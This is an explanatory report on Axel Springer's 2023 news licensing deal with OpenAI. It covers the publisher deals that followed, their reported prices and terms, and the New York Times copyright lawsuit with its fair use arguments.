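# Axel Springer's 2023 deal with OpenAI and the publisher licensing agreements that followed

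## What did Axel Springer and OpenAI agree, and what was new about it?

On 13 December 2023 Axel Springer, the Berlin media company that owns Politico, Business Insider and the German newspapers Bild and Welt, announced that it would license its journalism to OpenAI, the American maker of the chatbot ChatGPT. OpenAI would pay to train its language models (the systems that write ChatGPT's answers) on the publisher's articles and to give ChatGPT's users summaries of the publisher's current news. The Associated Press (AP), an American news agency, had sold OpenAI a narrower licence that July. Two weeks after Axel Springer's announcement, The New York Times sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft for copyright infringement. Licensing has since become common. By November 2026 Everything-PR's *Publisher AI Licensing Deals* (2026), a public relations site's running list, included more than 40 such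 agreements.

Neither company published the contract. Executives on both sides described its scope on the record, but all price figures come from press reports.

### Training use and display use

The agreement covers two uses of an article that are easy to confuse. Politico might, for example, publish a paywalled story about the European Commission delaying a rule on car emissions.

When OpenAI uses the story for training, it adds a copy to a huge collection of text. The model predicts each next word or word fragment in that text, and the training software adjusts the model's parameters (the billions of numbers that determine its output) when a prediction is wrong. The story changes those numbers slightly, and OpenAI cannot remove its effect when the licence ends without training a new model. Someone who asks about car emissions a year later may get an answer that the story helped shape,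 with no mention of Politico and no link.

In display use, which engineers call grounding or retrieval, ChatGPT looks up articles to answer a user's question. If a user asks whether the Commission has delayed the rule, for example, ChatGPT searches for recent coverage, fetches the Politico story and adds its text to the model's input along with the question. The model writes a summary, which appears with Politico's name and a link. Because the model's parameters don't change and the next user's question triggers another fetch, OpenAI can count display use and stop it on the day a licence expires. Display use also gives people without a subscription the gist of a story that Politico charges for.

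OpenAI's crawlers, the programs that fetch web pages, are divided in roughly the same way. GPTBot collects pages that may be used for training. According to OpenAI's description in the Reuters Institute's *How ChatGPT's responses change*, ChatGPT-User acts only on behalf of a user.

It was unclear whether OpenAI needed a license to train its models on Axel Springer's articles. AI companies argue that training is fair use, a US doctrine that allows some copying without permission. Courts decide whether copying qualifies by weighing four factors, including its purpose and its effect on the market for the work. TechCrunch's *OpenAI inks deal with Axel Springer on licensing news for model training* described OpenAI as hedging its bets in case the courts rejected the fair use argument.

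In the European Union, by contrast, Article 4 of the 2019 copyright directive requires member states to allow the copying of lawfully accessible works for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of material. This permission doesn't apply if the rightholder has expressly reserved its rights, for instance in a machine-readable form. The rule also covers commercial mining, as Wolters Kluwer's *The New Copyright Directive* explains. A European publisher therefore allows mining by default, but it can opt out and sell permission instead.

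Some Axel Springer sites had tried to block OpenAI's crawler, GPTBot, before the company signed the deal. In August 2023 OpenAI explained how site owners could do this with a few lines in robots.txt, a file of instructions for crawlers. By the end of that month welt.de had done so and Bild.de had not, according to The Decoder, a German site that covers AI, while SiliconANGLE (2023) reported a block at Insider, as Business Insider was then called. Crawlers obey robots.txt voluntarily, as the Reuters Institute pointed out in its study of the practice, and a block could not affect models that OpenAI had already trained. After the deal, Politico was open to AI crawlers but Business Insider still blocked GPTBot, according to Press Gazette, which thought this curious. Perhaps OpenAI receives the articles through a direct feed and does not need the crawler.

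### What Axel Springer added to the AP's deal

Under the July 2023 agreement, OpenAI licensed part of the AP's text archive, with stories going back to 1985, and the AP gained access to OpenAI's "technology and product expertise", according to their joint statement, carried by the trade association America's Newspapers. OpenAI also paid the AP, though neither side disclosed how much. Axios' *Axel Springer, OpenAI strike "real-time news" deal for ChatGPT* reported that OpenAI had paid its earlier news partners for two years of access.

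For the AP article *ChatGPT creator OpenAI signs deal with AP to license news stories*, O'Brien (2023) interviewed Nick Diakopoulos, a Northwestern University professor, and the analyst Ken Doctor. Diakopoulos saw the licence as a guard against whatever the courts might decide. Doctor was uneasy for the rest of the industry. Many newspapers had copied the AP when it put its content online for free in the 1990s, and he thought that had turned out very badly for them.

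Axel Springer's deal allowed ChatGPT to display the publisher's content in its answers, which the AP's earlier deal had not. The AP deal "wasn't about display of content", Tom Rubin, OpenAI's head of intellectual property and content, told Reuters in a story carried by BusinessLIVE. Rubin said ChatGPT would summarise Axel Springer's articles as soon as they were published, beginning in the first quarter of 2024.

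The companies' joint announcement, OpenAI's *Partnership with Axel Springer to deepen beneficial use of AI in journalism* (2023), extended this to "otherwise paid content" and promised attribution and links to the full articles. Axios noted that OpenAI had never before laid out plans for crediting news publishers in ChatGPT's responses. An unnamed source told Reuters that Axel Springer's content would also get a "favourable position" in ChatGPT's search results, to help it win visits and subscribers. Neither company mentioned this in the announcement. If true, it would matter a good deal, because users can't tell whether a source ranks highly because of its quality or because of a contract.

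The announcement also promised support for Axel Springer's own AI ventures that build on OpenAI's technology. This was less new, given what the AP had received. *Sam Altman's OpenAI agrees to pay German media giant Axel Springer* (Confino, 2023) reports, however, that according to a company spokesperson, the agreement made no provision for AI-generated content on the publisher's news sites.

### The price

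The Financial Times gave the fullest account of the payment, which The Business Standard relayed in *Global news publisher partners with OpenAI in landmark deal allowing news access*. Axel Springer would get a one-off sum for the use of its historical content in training, and a larger fee under an annual licence for access to newer material. The Decoder's *Axel Springer and OpenAI license agreement is worth "tens of millions"* (2023), which summarises the same report, adds that particularly popular content might earn extra. If so, the deal combined a flat fee with a smaller usage-based payment. Nobody has reported how OpenAI would measure popularity or how much a popular article would earn.

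The licence was non-exclusive, as Rubin confirmed, so Axel Springer could sell the same rights to OpenAI's competitors, and it did. Press Gazette lists a separate agreement with Microsoft, and Digiday records one from August 2024 with ProRata, a start-up that offered publishers half the subscription revenue from its AI search engine. *OpenAI Licenses News Archives*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, also describes the licence as non-exclusive but calls Axel Springer OpenAI's exclusive supplier of German-language news. Both could be true, since exclusive supply would bind only OpenAI, but no other report mentions it.

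Reports disagree on how much OpenAI agreed to pay. Cullen and Davalos, in Bloomberg's *OpenAI to pay Axel Springer SE tens of millions*, cited one person with direct knowledge of the three-year deal, who said OpenAI would pay tens of millions of euros. Engadget's *OpenAI will pay to train its models on Business Insider and Politico* took this as the total for all three years, which is the natural reading. The Financial Times reported tens of millions of euros a year. The Information, a technology publication, put it at about $13 million a year, a figure Everything-PR repeats. A year after the signing, Rasmus Kleis Nielsen, a professor of communication at the University of Copenhagen, wrote for Nieman Lab that people said the deal was worth about $10 million a year, well under 1% of Axel Springer's media revenue.

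The table works out what each figure implies, at the exchange rate of December 2023, roughly $1.08 to the euro.

| Press report | Value as reported | Per year | Over three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bloomberg (Cullen and Davalos) | Tens of millions of euros, three-year deal | About €7m to €33m | €20m to €99m |
| Financial Times (via The Business Standard) | Tens of millions of euros a year | €20m or more | €60m or more |
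| The Information (via Everything-PR) | About $13m a year | About €12m | About €36m ($39m) |
| Nielsen (in Nieman Lab) | About $10m a year | About €9m | About €28m ($30m) |

Differences in wording may explain most of the conflict between the reports, although the Financial Times' version, read literally, is worth at least €24 million more over the term than The Information's. A person close to the deal told the Financial Times that it was worth an annual "eight-digit" sum, meaning at least €10 million. A fee of about €12 million a year would fit that description and add up to tens of millions over three years, as Bloomberg reported. The likeliest total is therefore about €36 million, but this is an inference from press reports, and it is unclear whether any of these totals includes the one-off archive payment or the possible extra for popular articles.

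This was a good price at the time. In January 2024 The Information reported that OpenAI was offering other publishers between $1 million and $5 million, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI is offering news publishers as little as $1M* (2024). Press Gazette describes these as yearly offers. Axel Springer's $13 million would be more than twice the top of that range. If the three-year term ran from the signing, it ends in December 2026, when the two companies have to renew the licence or let it expire.

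### Döpfner's reasons

Mathias Döpfner, Axel Springer's chief executive, defended the deal in April 2024 at the INMA World News Media Congress in London. A delegate asked why he had "made a pact with the devil" and what he thought of The New York Times' lawsuit. Döpfner replied that lawsuits and deals could proceed at the same time and that both might contribute to a good outcome (Ponsford, 2024, *Why Axel Springer CEO Mathias Dopfner made 'pact with the devil'*).

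He said he had fought for 15 years for the EU copyright reform of 2019, but publishers then lacked the collective bargaining power to make the platforms pay under it. Language models now threatened to make the whole effort useless, so he approached Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and had a deal within two months. He thought it smarter to "establish the principle as a matter of fact through a deal" than to spend another three or five years on lawsuits and regulation. Axel Springer had given a similar reason at the signing, telling the Financial Times that publishers had been "deers in the headlights" as Google and Facebook came along.

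This is a reasonable argument for moving early, but a weaker one for having established a principle, because the contract did not oblige OpenAI or Google to pay anyone else. Döpfner seems to have recognized this, since in the same talk he called for a new legal framework and said that copyright "as we know it" would not protect intellectual property. *Axel Springer CEO on OpenAI deal* (2024), a second account of the talk, reports that he ranked that protection above short-term money.

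He also told the congress that the deal was "not that much driven by data delivery for training purposes", which he said might be only a short-term gain. The most important part, he said, was delivering new stories and being paid for them. This is slightly at odds with the announcement he had put his name to four months earlier, in which the companies said explicitly that the collaboration involved training OpenAI's models. Rubin had added that OpenAI would pay for this and that the material included the archive.

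Döpfner's account is fairly accurate, though, about what most of the money was for. The announcement begins with the summaries in ChatGPT and mentions training only at the end. The Financial Times reported a single payment for the archive and a larger, recurring fee for newer material. Once a publisher has sold its archive for training, it has little left to bargain with except fresh news, which it can keep selling. But OpenAI also paid for training, and Engadget reported that this would use current articles as well as the archive. The models will keep whatever they learned from that material after the contract ends.

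### Objections to the partner

Much of the early criticism in Germany was about Axel Springer itself. The Decoder reported that OpenAI's announcement drew many hostile comments on social media, mainly because Germans associate the publisher with its tabloid, Bild. Basic Thinking (2023), a German technology blog, criticised the publisher at length the day after the signing. Bild has received more reprimands than any other newspaper from the German Press Council, the industry's self-regulatory body, for faults such as careless reporting and treating suspects as guilty. Shortly before the 2021 federal election, Döpfner had written to Bild's editor "Please stärke die FDP", asking him to strengthen the Free Democrats, a pro-business party. The blog also criticised Welt, citing a study in which that paper, with a share of 43%, had published more climate-sceptical articles than any other German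 newspaper between June 2012 and May 2013. It found the companies' talk of strengthening "independent journalism" hard to reconcile with this record.

The objection is stronger against showing Bild's content in answers than against training on it, although the blog Basic Thinking was most alarmed about training. Bild is one of a vast number of sources in the training data, but a summary of its reporting might be most of what a user reads in an answer about today's news. Attribution helps because readers who see the paper's name can discount the summary, but a guaranteed "favourable position" would undo some of that help.

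VentureBeat reported that others complained on X that OpenAI was paying a large publisher after scraping the work of smaller outlets and individuals without asking. The Decoder thought Axel Springer's articles were probably already in the training data of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. On that view, OpenAI was partly paying for past copying of work owned by a company large enough to pose a legal threat.

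## How far did later deals repeat its terms?

In the six months after Axel Springer signed, OpenAI made deals with at least seven more publishers. The basic terms hardly changed. OpenAI could train on the articles and show summaries of them in ChatGPT, and the publisher got money and usually some help with AI. But prices and contract lengths varied a great deal. Since then, some publishers have begun to charge by use, and OpenAI has announced several deals without mentioning training.

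### The deals of 2024

In March 2024 OpenAI announced its next two partners together: Le Monde, the French daily, and Prisa Media, the Spanish group that owns El País. According to OpenAI's *Global news partnerships*, ChatGPT would show summaries of their articles with attribution and links, and the articles would also help train OpenAI's models. In its own statement, Le Monde called this a long-term agreement covering both training and "answer engine services". DDG, a French business site, reported that the two companies' teams could also use OpenAI's technology to develop new projects.

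The Financial Times followed with a deal on 29 April. It let ChatGPT quote or summarise the paper's stories as they appeared, with a link to each one. An OpenAI spokesperson confirmed in Nieman Lab's *The Financial Times inks new licensing deal with OpenAI* (2024) that the company could also train on the paper's archive, including paywalled articles.

OpenAI was vaguer about training when it signed a deal with News Corp, the owner of The Wall Street Journal and The Times of London, on 22 May. OpenAI's *A landmark multi-year global partnership with News Corp* (2024) says the company can display current and archived articles in answers and use them to "enhance its products". That phrase probably covers training, but OpenAI didn't use the word.

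Dotdash Meredith (now People Inc.), the American publisher of People and Allrecipes, signed the same month. Its chief executive, Neil Vogel, later described the contract as an "all you can eat" lump sum, according to Digiday's *A timeline of the major deals between publishers and AI tech companies*. The best guide to its other terms is Marshall's *Key questions around OpenAI's licensing deals with publishers*, which lists training, prominent display and joint product work as common to all the deals OpenAI had made by then. The list slightly overstates what the deals shared, since OpenAI announced no joint products with News Corp, which instead offered its "journalistic expertise" to OpenAI.

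The table compares the five. Where a cell names no source, the information comes from the companies.

| Publisher | Date | Length | Training use | Display use | Archive | Money | OpenAI tools for the publisher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Le Monde | March 2024 | Five years (Everything-PR) | Yes | Yes | Yes (Marshall) | Undisclosed | Yes, for new projects |
| Prisa Media | March 2024 | Multi-year (Everything-PR) | Yes | Yes | Not announced | Undisclosed | Not announced |
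| Financial Times | April 2024 | Multi-year (Everything-PR) | Yes | Yes | Yes, with paywalled articles | $5m to $10m a year (press reports) | Joint product work (Marshall) |
| News Corp | May 2024 | Five years (press reports) | Probably ("enhance its products") | Yes | Yes | About $50m a year in cash and credits (press reports) | Credits (press reports) |
| Dotdash Meredith | May 2024 | Not announced | Yes (Marshall) | Yes (Marshall) | Yes (Marshall) | A lump sum, per its chief executive | Joint product work (Marshall) |

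The Atlantic and Vox Media, which then owned The Verge and New York Magazine, announced similar agreements on 29 May. GZERO Media's *Publishers are cashing in on AI* noted that nobody had yet reported a price for either deal.

News Corp got far more than anyone else. The Wall Street Journal put the deal at about $250 million over five years. That is $50 million a year, nearly four times the $13 million that The Information reported for Axel Springer. Marshall relays the figure as "up to" $250 million, and Everything-PR as more than that. The total includes credits for the use of OpenAI's technology as well as cash, and neither account gives the split, so the cash could be well under $50 million a year. News Corp can spend the credits only with OpenAI, and they presumably cost OpenAI less to provide than their face value.

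### Was Axel Springer's deal a template?

The similarities in the table don't establish that later deals used Axel Springer's as a template. OpenAI might have offered every publisher, including Axel Springer, the same package, or both sides might have wanted the same things each time.

Later publishers couldn't have copied the clauses of Axel Springer's contract, which is secret, but they could read the announcement and ask for whatever it promised. OpenAI encouraged comparison with Axel Springer's deal when it announced those with Le Monde and Prisa. It grouped all three as partnerships that help publishers reach new audiences, and described the AP separately as a contributor to training.

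The best evidence for a standard package is a set of leaked slides, obtained by the advertising trade magazine Adweek in May 2024, in which OpenAI pitched its Preferred Publisher Program. The Decoder's *OpenAI thinks it knows what media is "high quality"* summarises the offer. OpenAI would get a publisher's archive and current articles. The publisher would get more prominent placement in ChatGPT, such as quotes inside the answer and links below it, and payments that depended partly on how many people viewed its content. According to Marshall, OpenAI would pay a fixed fee for training on the archive, plus a variable amount that rose with users' engagement.

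Much of this matches what the press had reported about Axel Springer, including the "favourable position" in search results and the possible extra payment for popular articles. Adweek's report named Axel Springer as a member of the program, together with the AP, the Financial Times, Le Monde and Dotdash Meredith. OpenAI had been courting publishers through the program since July 2023, according to Best of AI's *Leaked Deck Reveals How OpenAI Is Pitching Publisher Partnerships* (2024), a summary of the Adweek story. Döpfner said that his deal took two months, so his talks with Altman can hardly have begun before October. Axel Springer therefore probably signed a version of OpenAI's offer rather than inventing terms that OpenAI later gave to others.

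The leaked slides are limited evidence. OpenAI told Adweek that they were out of date and contained "a number of mischaracterizations". Because they leaked in May 2024, they also can't show what OpenAI was offering the previous summer, and the company may well have added terms after bargaining with Axel Springer. The program's members did not all have the same contract either. The AP was a member, but its original agreement did not cover display.

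Publishers' weak bargaining position would help explain why they accepted a standard offer. Le Monde's chief executive, Louis Dreyfus, told The Wall Street Journal that without an agreement, AI companies would use the paper's articles anyway and the paper would get nothing. A publisher that believes this is unlikely to insist on unusual clauses.

But OpenAI's slides can't explain why other AI companies bought much the same rights. Amazon's 2025 deal with The New York Times covers both summaries and training, and so does a 2026 deal between News Corp and Meta, the owner of Facebook. These companies seem more likely to have bought both rights because a chatbot maker needs them than because they were copying OpenAI. Old articles help to train the model, and new ones let it answer questions about current events. Publishers want to be paid and to have their names and links on the answers.

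Help with AI tools is more distinctive of OpenAI. The Guardian's deal came with a plan to introduce ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for businesses, across the company, according to OpenAI (2025). Axios, an American news site, is using OpenAI's technology to build its own products, and OpenAI also funded four new Axios local newsrooms. Everything-PR lists a September 2026 deal in which Village Media, a Canadian local news company, gets funding, technical support and credits. Offering tools is convenient for OpenAI because they cost it relatively little and the publishers that supply its content also become its customers.

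The 2024 deals shared an outline that could fairly be called a template, though OpenAI has a better claim to have written it than Axel Springer. The prices, which ranged from $5 million to $50 million a year, and the contract lengths did not follow a template. Publishers don't seem to think they have a standard contract. *New York Times among surge of sign-ups to publisher AI coalition SPUR* (Tobitt, 2026) describes a group of publishers that was still seeking common standards for AI licensing in October 2026.

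### Training fades from the announcements

The Washington Post signed a deal with OpenAI in April 2025. ChatGPT would show summaries and quotes from the Post's articles, with links, but the announcement had nothing about training, which Digiday thought notable.

The same is true of the deal that OpenAI announced on 18 November 2026 with Groupe Figaro, publisher of the French daily Le Figaro. It covers current and archived articles, which ChatGPT will show as summaries and excerpts with links. Le Figaro also plans to give ChatGPT Enterprise to various teams. OpenAI did not mention training in the announcement. Two days earlier, it had announced a partnership with the media division of LVMH, the luxury goods group that owns Les Echos, Le Parisien and Paris Match. Everything-PR counts 17 titles in that agreement and gives no price for either French deal.

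This doesn't prove that OpenAI can't train on Le Figaro. OpenAI also avoided the word "training" with News Corp in 2024, while getting access to the archive and permission to improve its products. The Le Figaro deal includes the archive too, and old articles are useful for training as well as for answering questions in ChatGPT. OpenAI may also have a legal reason not to mention training. It argues in court that it needs no permission to train on news articles, and it gains little by advertising that it pays for permission.

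Still, there is evidence that later deals put less emphasis on training. Rob Kelly, who hosts the show Media & the Machine, keeps a spreadsheet of 99 content licensing deals with AI companies. He said on a podcast in September 2026 that the vast majority of deals announced in 2024 included training, but that training is now the emphasis in roughly 40 to 50 percent (The Media Copilot, *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing*, 2026). He thinks the money is moving towards the use of content when a chatbot answers a question.

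Kelly's two figures measure slightly different things. A deal can include training without emphasising it, so the share of new deals that permit training could be well above half. His list also includes companies other than news publishers, such as the review site Yelp. Kelly rejects the idea that AI companies have run out of training material or stopped wanting more.

The direction of the change makes sense, however, because a company can train on an archive once and keep the benefit, but it needs new articles every day. OpenAI seems to have expected the change. In the slides that Adweek obtained, it estimated that about a quarter of its users treated ChatGPT like a web browser and expected that most eventually would. Adweek's sources said that even then the program was mainly about access to the latest articles.

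Some contracts with OpenAI's competitors still cover training. In December 2025 Meta signed seven publishers, including CNN, Fox News and People Inc., to bring their content into its language model, Llama. According to Everything-PR, Meta's March 2026 deal with News Corp covers archived and new articles, both for its chatbot and for training. Companies that started licensing content later may still want the archives that OpenAI licensed in 2023 and 2024. If so, some of the change Kelly found may reflect which companies are signing deals, and when.

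### New buyers and new ways to pay

Meta agreed to pay News Corp up to $50 million a year. *Who's suing AI and who's signing* (Tobitt, 2026) gives the same figure. The deal lasts at least three years, so it could be worth $150 million or more. Together with the OpenAI deal, it could bring News Corp as much as $100 million a year, partly in credits. When Marshall wrote in 2024, it was unclear whether publishers who signed with OpenAI could also sell to others. Evidently News Corp could, as could Le Monde, which has since signed with Meta and the AI search company Perplexity.

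Prices at the lower end of the market have barely changed. In September 2026 OpenAI signed its first deals with Indian newspaper groups. E4m, an Indian trade publication, reported that they were worth about $5 million a year for Bennett, Coleman and Co, which publishes The Times of India, and about $3 million for the Indian Express Group. Neither company has confirmed its figure, according to Everything-PR. Both figures would fall within the $1 million to $5 million that OpenAI was reportedly offering publishers in January 2024, before it had more than a billion weekly users.

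The more important change is that some buyers now pay by usage. Microsoft runs a marketplace that pays publishers each time an AI product uses their content, and its own assistant, Copilot, was the first to take part. USA Today Co., the AP and People Inc. joined in the autumn of 2025. Vogel called this "a la carte", in contrast to his lump sum from OpenAI, and said he was happy with either, but the AP's chief revenue officer, Kristin Heitmann, told Digiday that it was "very early days and experimental". In 2026 Amazon made a usage-based deal with Reach, the British publisher of the Mirror and the Express, covering Amazon's Nova model and Alexa assistant.

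As publishers sell more display rights and fewer training rights, they can charge by use more easily, because a company can count how often it displays their work, which nobody can do for answers that draw on something the model learned in training.

Usage-based payment also moves risk to the publisher. Suppose a chatbot fetches a newspaper's articles 100 million times a year and its maker pays 5 cents each time, or $5 million. If people ask three times as many questions about the news, the newspaper gets $15 million, whereas a flat fee would have stayed at $5 million. But if the company adjusts its search system to favour free sources, the newspaper may get almost nothing. The AI company controls both the search system and the count. Some publishers told Marshall in 2024 that payment by use would probably work to OpenAI's advantage, and that worry seems sensible unless they can audit the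 count.

Other arrangements share revenue. ProRata, the start-up that Axel Springer signed with in 2024, promises publishers half, but as far as Kelly knows it hasn't paid them yet. Yelp instead gets potential customers from its agreement with OpenAI, because a user who asks ChatGPT about plumbers can press a button to request a quote. Kelly thinks newspapers could sell subscriptions in the same way.

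OpenAI has changed its terms less than its rivals have. Its 2024 slides included variable payments, but Vogel's description suggests that the fixed part dominated in at least one contract. The company is also testing advertisements in ChatGPT. At a publishers' congress in June 2026, its head of media partnerships, Varun Shetty, was asked whether it was considering sharing revenue from ads shown next to publishers' content. He replied, "Not at this point," according to *OpenAI not planning to share advertising revenue with publishers* (Tobitt, 2026).

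### Renewals

Axel Springer's licence probably runs out this month. Neither company has announced a renewal, and Everything-PR's list, updated on 26 November 2026, shows only their original agreement.

That silence is weak evidence of a break. The AP's two-year deal should have run out in July 2025, and the same list shows no renewal for it either. Companies can extend a contract or let it lapse without announcing it. Lupa Systems and Penske Media, which now own Vox Media's brands, also have not disclosed whether the agreement with OpenAI still applies, according to Foundation, a marketing company.

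In the one public renewal, on 3 December 2026, OpenAI and Future, the British publisher of PC Gamer and Tom's Guide, extended a partnership that dates from 2024. Future will continue to bring "specialist news and lifestyle content to ChatGPT", according to GlobeNewswire's *OpenAI and Future renew strategic partnership on specialist content* (2026). It will also give ChatGPT Enterprise to its whole organisation to "support employees in their day-to-day work". Le Figaro had used almost the same phrase two weeks earlier to explain its own plans for ChatGPT Enterprise, which suggests that OpenAI now supplies some of the wording. Future renewed from a weak position. According to Kerr's *GamesRadar+, PC Gamer, and Edge owner Future renews OpenAI partnership* (2026), it was cutting jobs and had just reported an annual loss of £202.2 million.

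Axel Springer has more to sell than Future does, but OpenAI has already bought Axel Springer's archive, so nearly all of what it paid under a second contract would have to be for new articles.

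## Why did The New York Times sue, and what has the case settled?

The New York Times was also in talks with OpenAI in 2023, but on 27 December, two weeks after Axel Springer signed, it sued OpenAI and Microsoft in a federal court in Manhattan. Nearly three years later, Judge Sidney Stein has not ruled on whether the companies needed permission to train on the paper's articles. He has mostly decided which claims can go forward. Licences like Axel Springer's have become evidence in the argument over fair use.

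### The talks and the complaint

In its complaint, the Times wrote that it had approached both companies in April 2023, seeking a deal that included payment and technical limits on what the chatbots could reproduce. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* describes "good-faith discussions" and says the company learned of the suit by reading the Times. In January 2024 OpenAI added that the talks were about displaying current articles in ChatGPT with attribution, and still seemed to be going well on 19 December. If so, OpenAI was offering the Times something close to what Axel Springer had just accepted. But a display deal pays for future articles, and much of the Times' complaint was about past copying.

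The Times alleged that OpenAI and Microsoft had copied millions of its articles to build products that competed with it. It attached 100 examples of GPT-4 reproducing long passages almost word for word. OpenAI said the paper had obtained them by manipulating its prompts to GPT-4. The Times asked for billions of dollars in damages, an order to stop the copying, and the destruction of models and training sets that contained its work.

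The possible damages help explain why a publisher might sue instead of signing. US law lets a copyright owner claim between $750 and $30,000 for each infringed work without proving a loss, and more if the infringement was wilful. The Times asserts rights in 6,030,928 articles published from 1928 to 2024, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case*. If every article counted, the minimum award would be about $4.5 billion. But the two sides disagree about whether to count articles or whole issues. A daily paper has about 35,000 issues over that period, so counting issues would lower the minimum to about $27 million, roughly what some publishers get from one or two years of a licence.

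But the Times has to pay its lawyers, which cost it $10.8 million in 2024 alone, and it could lose. A publisher that signs gets a known sum straight away and leaves the legal question open. It can also benefit if the Times wins, since the precedent would strengthen every American publisher's position, while only the Times and its fellow plaintiffs would have paid for the lawsuit. Suing therefore makes most sense for a publisher with a huge archive and enough money to wait. Döpfner's warning that litigation would take another three to five years now looks about right.

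### What the judge has decided

OpenAI and Microsoft first asked Stein to dismiss the case. In March 2025 he threw out some claims but let most of the case continue, according to the Associated Press's *Judge allows newspaper copyright lawsuit against OpenAI to proceed*. In the opinion that followed on 4 April, Stein found that the newspapers' examples supported a "plausible inference" that ChatGPT's users were infringing copyright, as IPWatchdog's *New York Judge Keeps Key Aspects of Suit Against OpenAI Alive* (2025) reported. He did not find that OpenAI had done anything wrong, because at this stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides only whether the alleged conduct would break the law.

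In the same opinion, Stein wrote that two works are not legally "substantially similar" if they share only facts and ideas. OpenAI now relies on this to defend ChatGPT's summaries of the news.

That April, a judicial panel also sent a dozen similar cases to Stein's court, including one from the Authors Guild. The news plaintiffs now include the New York Daily News and its sister papers, the technology publisher Ziff Davis, the Center for Investigative Reporting and The Intercept. In August 2026 Stein refused to let the newspapers widen their claims about Microsoft's role in training OpenAI's models because they had asked too late (Whitford (2026), in *US judge spares Microsoft expanded AI infringement claims by newspapers*).

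On 4 September 2026 both sides asked for summary judgment, a ruling without trial. They answered each other's motions in October. In *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*, Hendrix (2026) counted 56 outside briefs that Stein accepted on 6 November. By 24 November the written arguments in the authors' case were complete but the court had not scheduled a hearing, according to the Authors Guild's *Fair Use Goes to the Judge* (2026). If Stein finds that important facts are in dispute, a jury will have to decide them.

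### Twenty-four verbatim outputs

The two sides spent much of 2025 fighting over ChatGPT's records. OpenAI says the Times first demanded 1.4 billion user conversations. A magistrate judge, Ona Wang, ordered the company to produce 20 million with identifying details removed, and Stein rejected its appeal in January 2026. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reported that in March Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million, from before it installed a filter to block copied text.

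OpenAI's expert searched the 20 million conversations for the plaintiffs' articles and found 24 cases of verbatim copying, or about one in 830,000 conversations, according to OpenAI's *Defendants' Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026). The publishers' experts found even lower rates, and the longest copied passages anyone identified were 29 and 43 words. The publishers also used more than 250 million prompts to try to force the models to reproduce articles. By OpenAI's account, they got parts of fewer than 2.6% of the articles they are suing over, and on average under 4.4% of the text of each of those articles.

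The count is good evidence that people rarely use ChatGPT to read old Times articles for free, and it makes the 100 examples in the complaint look unrepresentative. It is much weaker evidence on the rest of the case. It leaves out paraphrases and summaries, which ChatGPT normally produces when it answers a question about the news, and it doesn't show whether OpenAI was legally allowed to copy the articles for training.

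The publishers dispute that the evidence record is complete. In July 2026 they asked the court to sanction OpenAI for what the Daily News' lawyer called "hiding and destroying evidence" (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026, *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*). Until the court decides that request, they are seeking summary judgment on ChatGPT-style answers against Microsoft alone.

### The arguments over training and display

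OpenAI argues that its purpose in training on Times articles is "transformative", the legal term for a use that adds something new instead of replacing the original. It says the Times wrote the articles for people to read, while OpenAI used them to extract patterns of language and facts about the world, and that nobody owns facts. OpenAI also argues that the copying did no harm, pointing out that more than 95% of the Times articles in the case appeared before it was founded in 2015, that two-thirds appeared before 1981, and that the Times has gained revenue and subscribers since ChatGPT's launch.

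The publishers reply that the companies copied whole articles for the same purpose as the articles themselves, delivering news to readers. PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026) summarises their brief. The publishers also argue that the defendants must prove there was no market harm, and that the defendants' own experts admit the models did not need news articles to learn general skills. That admission weakens OpenAI's excuse for taking the articles, but it also suggests that a licence to train on them may not be worth much.

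The publishers' other theory is "market dilution", the idea that cheap machine-written articles will flood the market even if they don't copy anyone's work. The publishers calculate that generating a million 500-word articles through OpenAI's paid service would cost about $6,800.

The US government took OpenAI's side on training. In its *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026), the US Department of Justice called training extraordinarily transformative and rejected the dilution theory. It compared charging for training to making Joan Didion pay Ernest Hemingway for every piece she published because, as a teenager, she had typed out his stories to learn how the sentences worked. It also warned that compulsory licences would favour the largest AI companies, which can afford them, and the old media companies that own the most text. It said that chatbot output is a separate legal question.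 The government isn't a party to the case, and Stein doesn't have to follow its view.

OpenAI defends display use separately. ChatGPT first gets links and short snippets from Microsoft's search engine Bing, then fetches only the pages that look useful. OpenAI says more than 96% of the copies the publishers complain about were just these snippets, and that ChatGPT takes facts from the pages and puts them in its own words. It also claims the publishers gave implied permission. OpenAI announced its browsing crawler in March 2023 and explained how to block it, but the Times didn't block it for nearly a year.

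The argument about permission seems weak. According to its complaint, the Times was raising copyright concerns with OpenAI within weeks of that announcement, which seems inconsistent with consent. The publishers also say that copyright doesn't require them to opt out. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, took a position between the two sides, telling the court that training was probably fair use but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably is not (Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*).

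### How licences became evidence

The fourth fair use factor covers harm to the "potential market" for a work, which can include lost licence fees as well as lost readers. The leading case in Stein's circuit is *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco* (1994), about an oil company that photocopied journal articles for its scientists. The appeals court ruled against Texaco, partly because publishers already sold permission to make such copies through a clearing house, so Texaco's unlicensed copying had cost them fees.

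The Times can make the same argument about OpenAI. It can point to deals with Axel Springer, News Corp and dozens of others, many of them signed by OpenAI itself, as proof that AI companies pay for news. In the companion case, the Authors Guild also argues that OpenAI deprived writers of licensing revenue. An article in ProMarket, a publication on competition policy, argues that by signing these deals, AI companies are building a market that could defeat their own claim to fair use.

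Opponents object that this is circular. Anyone who copies without paying deprives the owner of whatever the owner would have charged, so if that always counted as harm, no copying would ever be fair. And the owner is entitled to charge only if the copying is not fair use, which is what the court has to decide. The Texaco court recognised this problem and counted only markets that were "traditional, reasonable, or likely to be developed". Record companies say an existing market is enough to meet that test. The RIAA's *Amicus Brief in Support of Plaintiffs' Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026), filed in a music case against Anthropic, argues that the market's existence removes "The Danger of Circularity".

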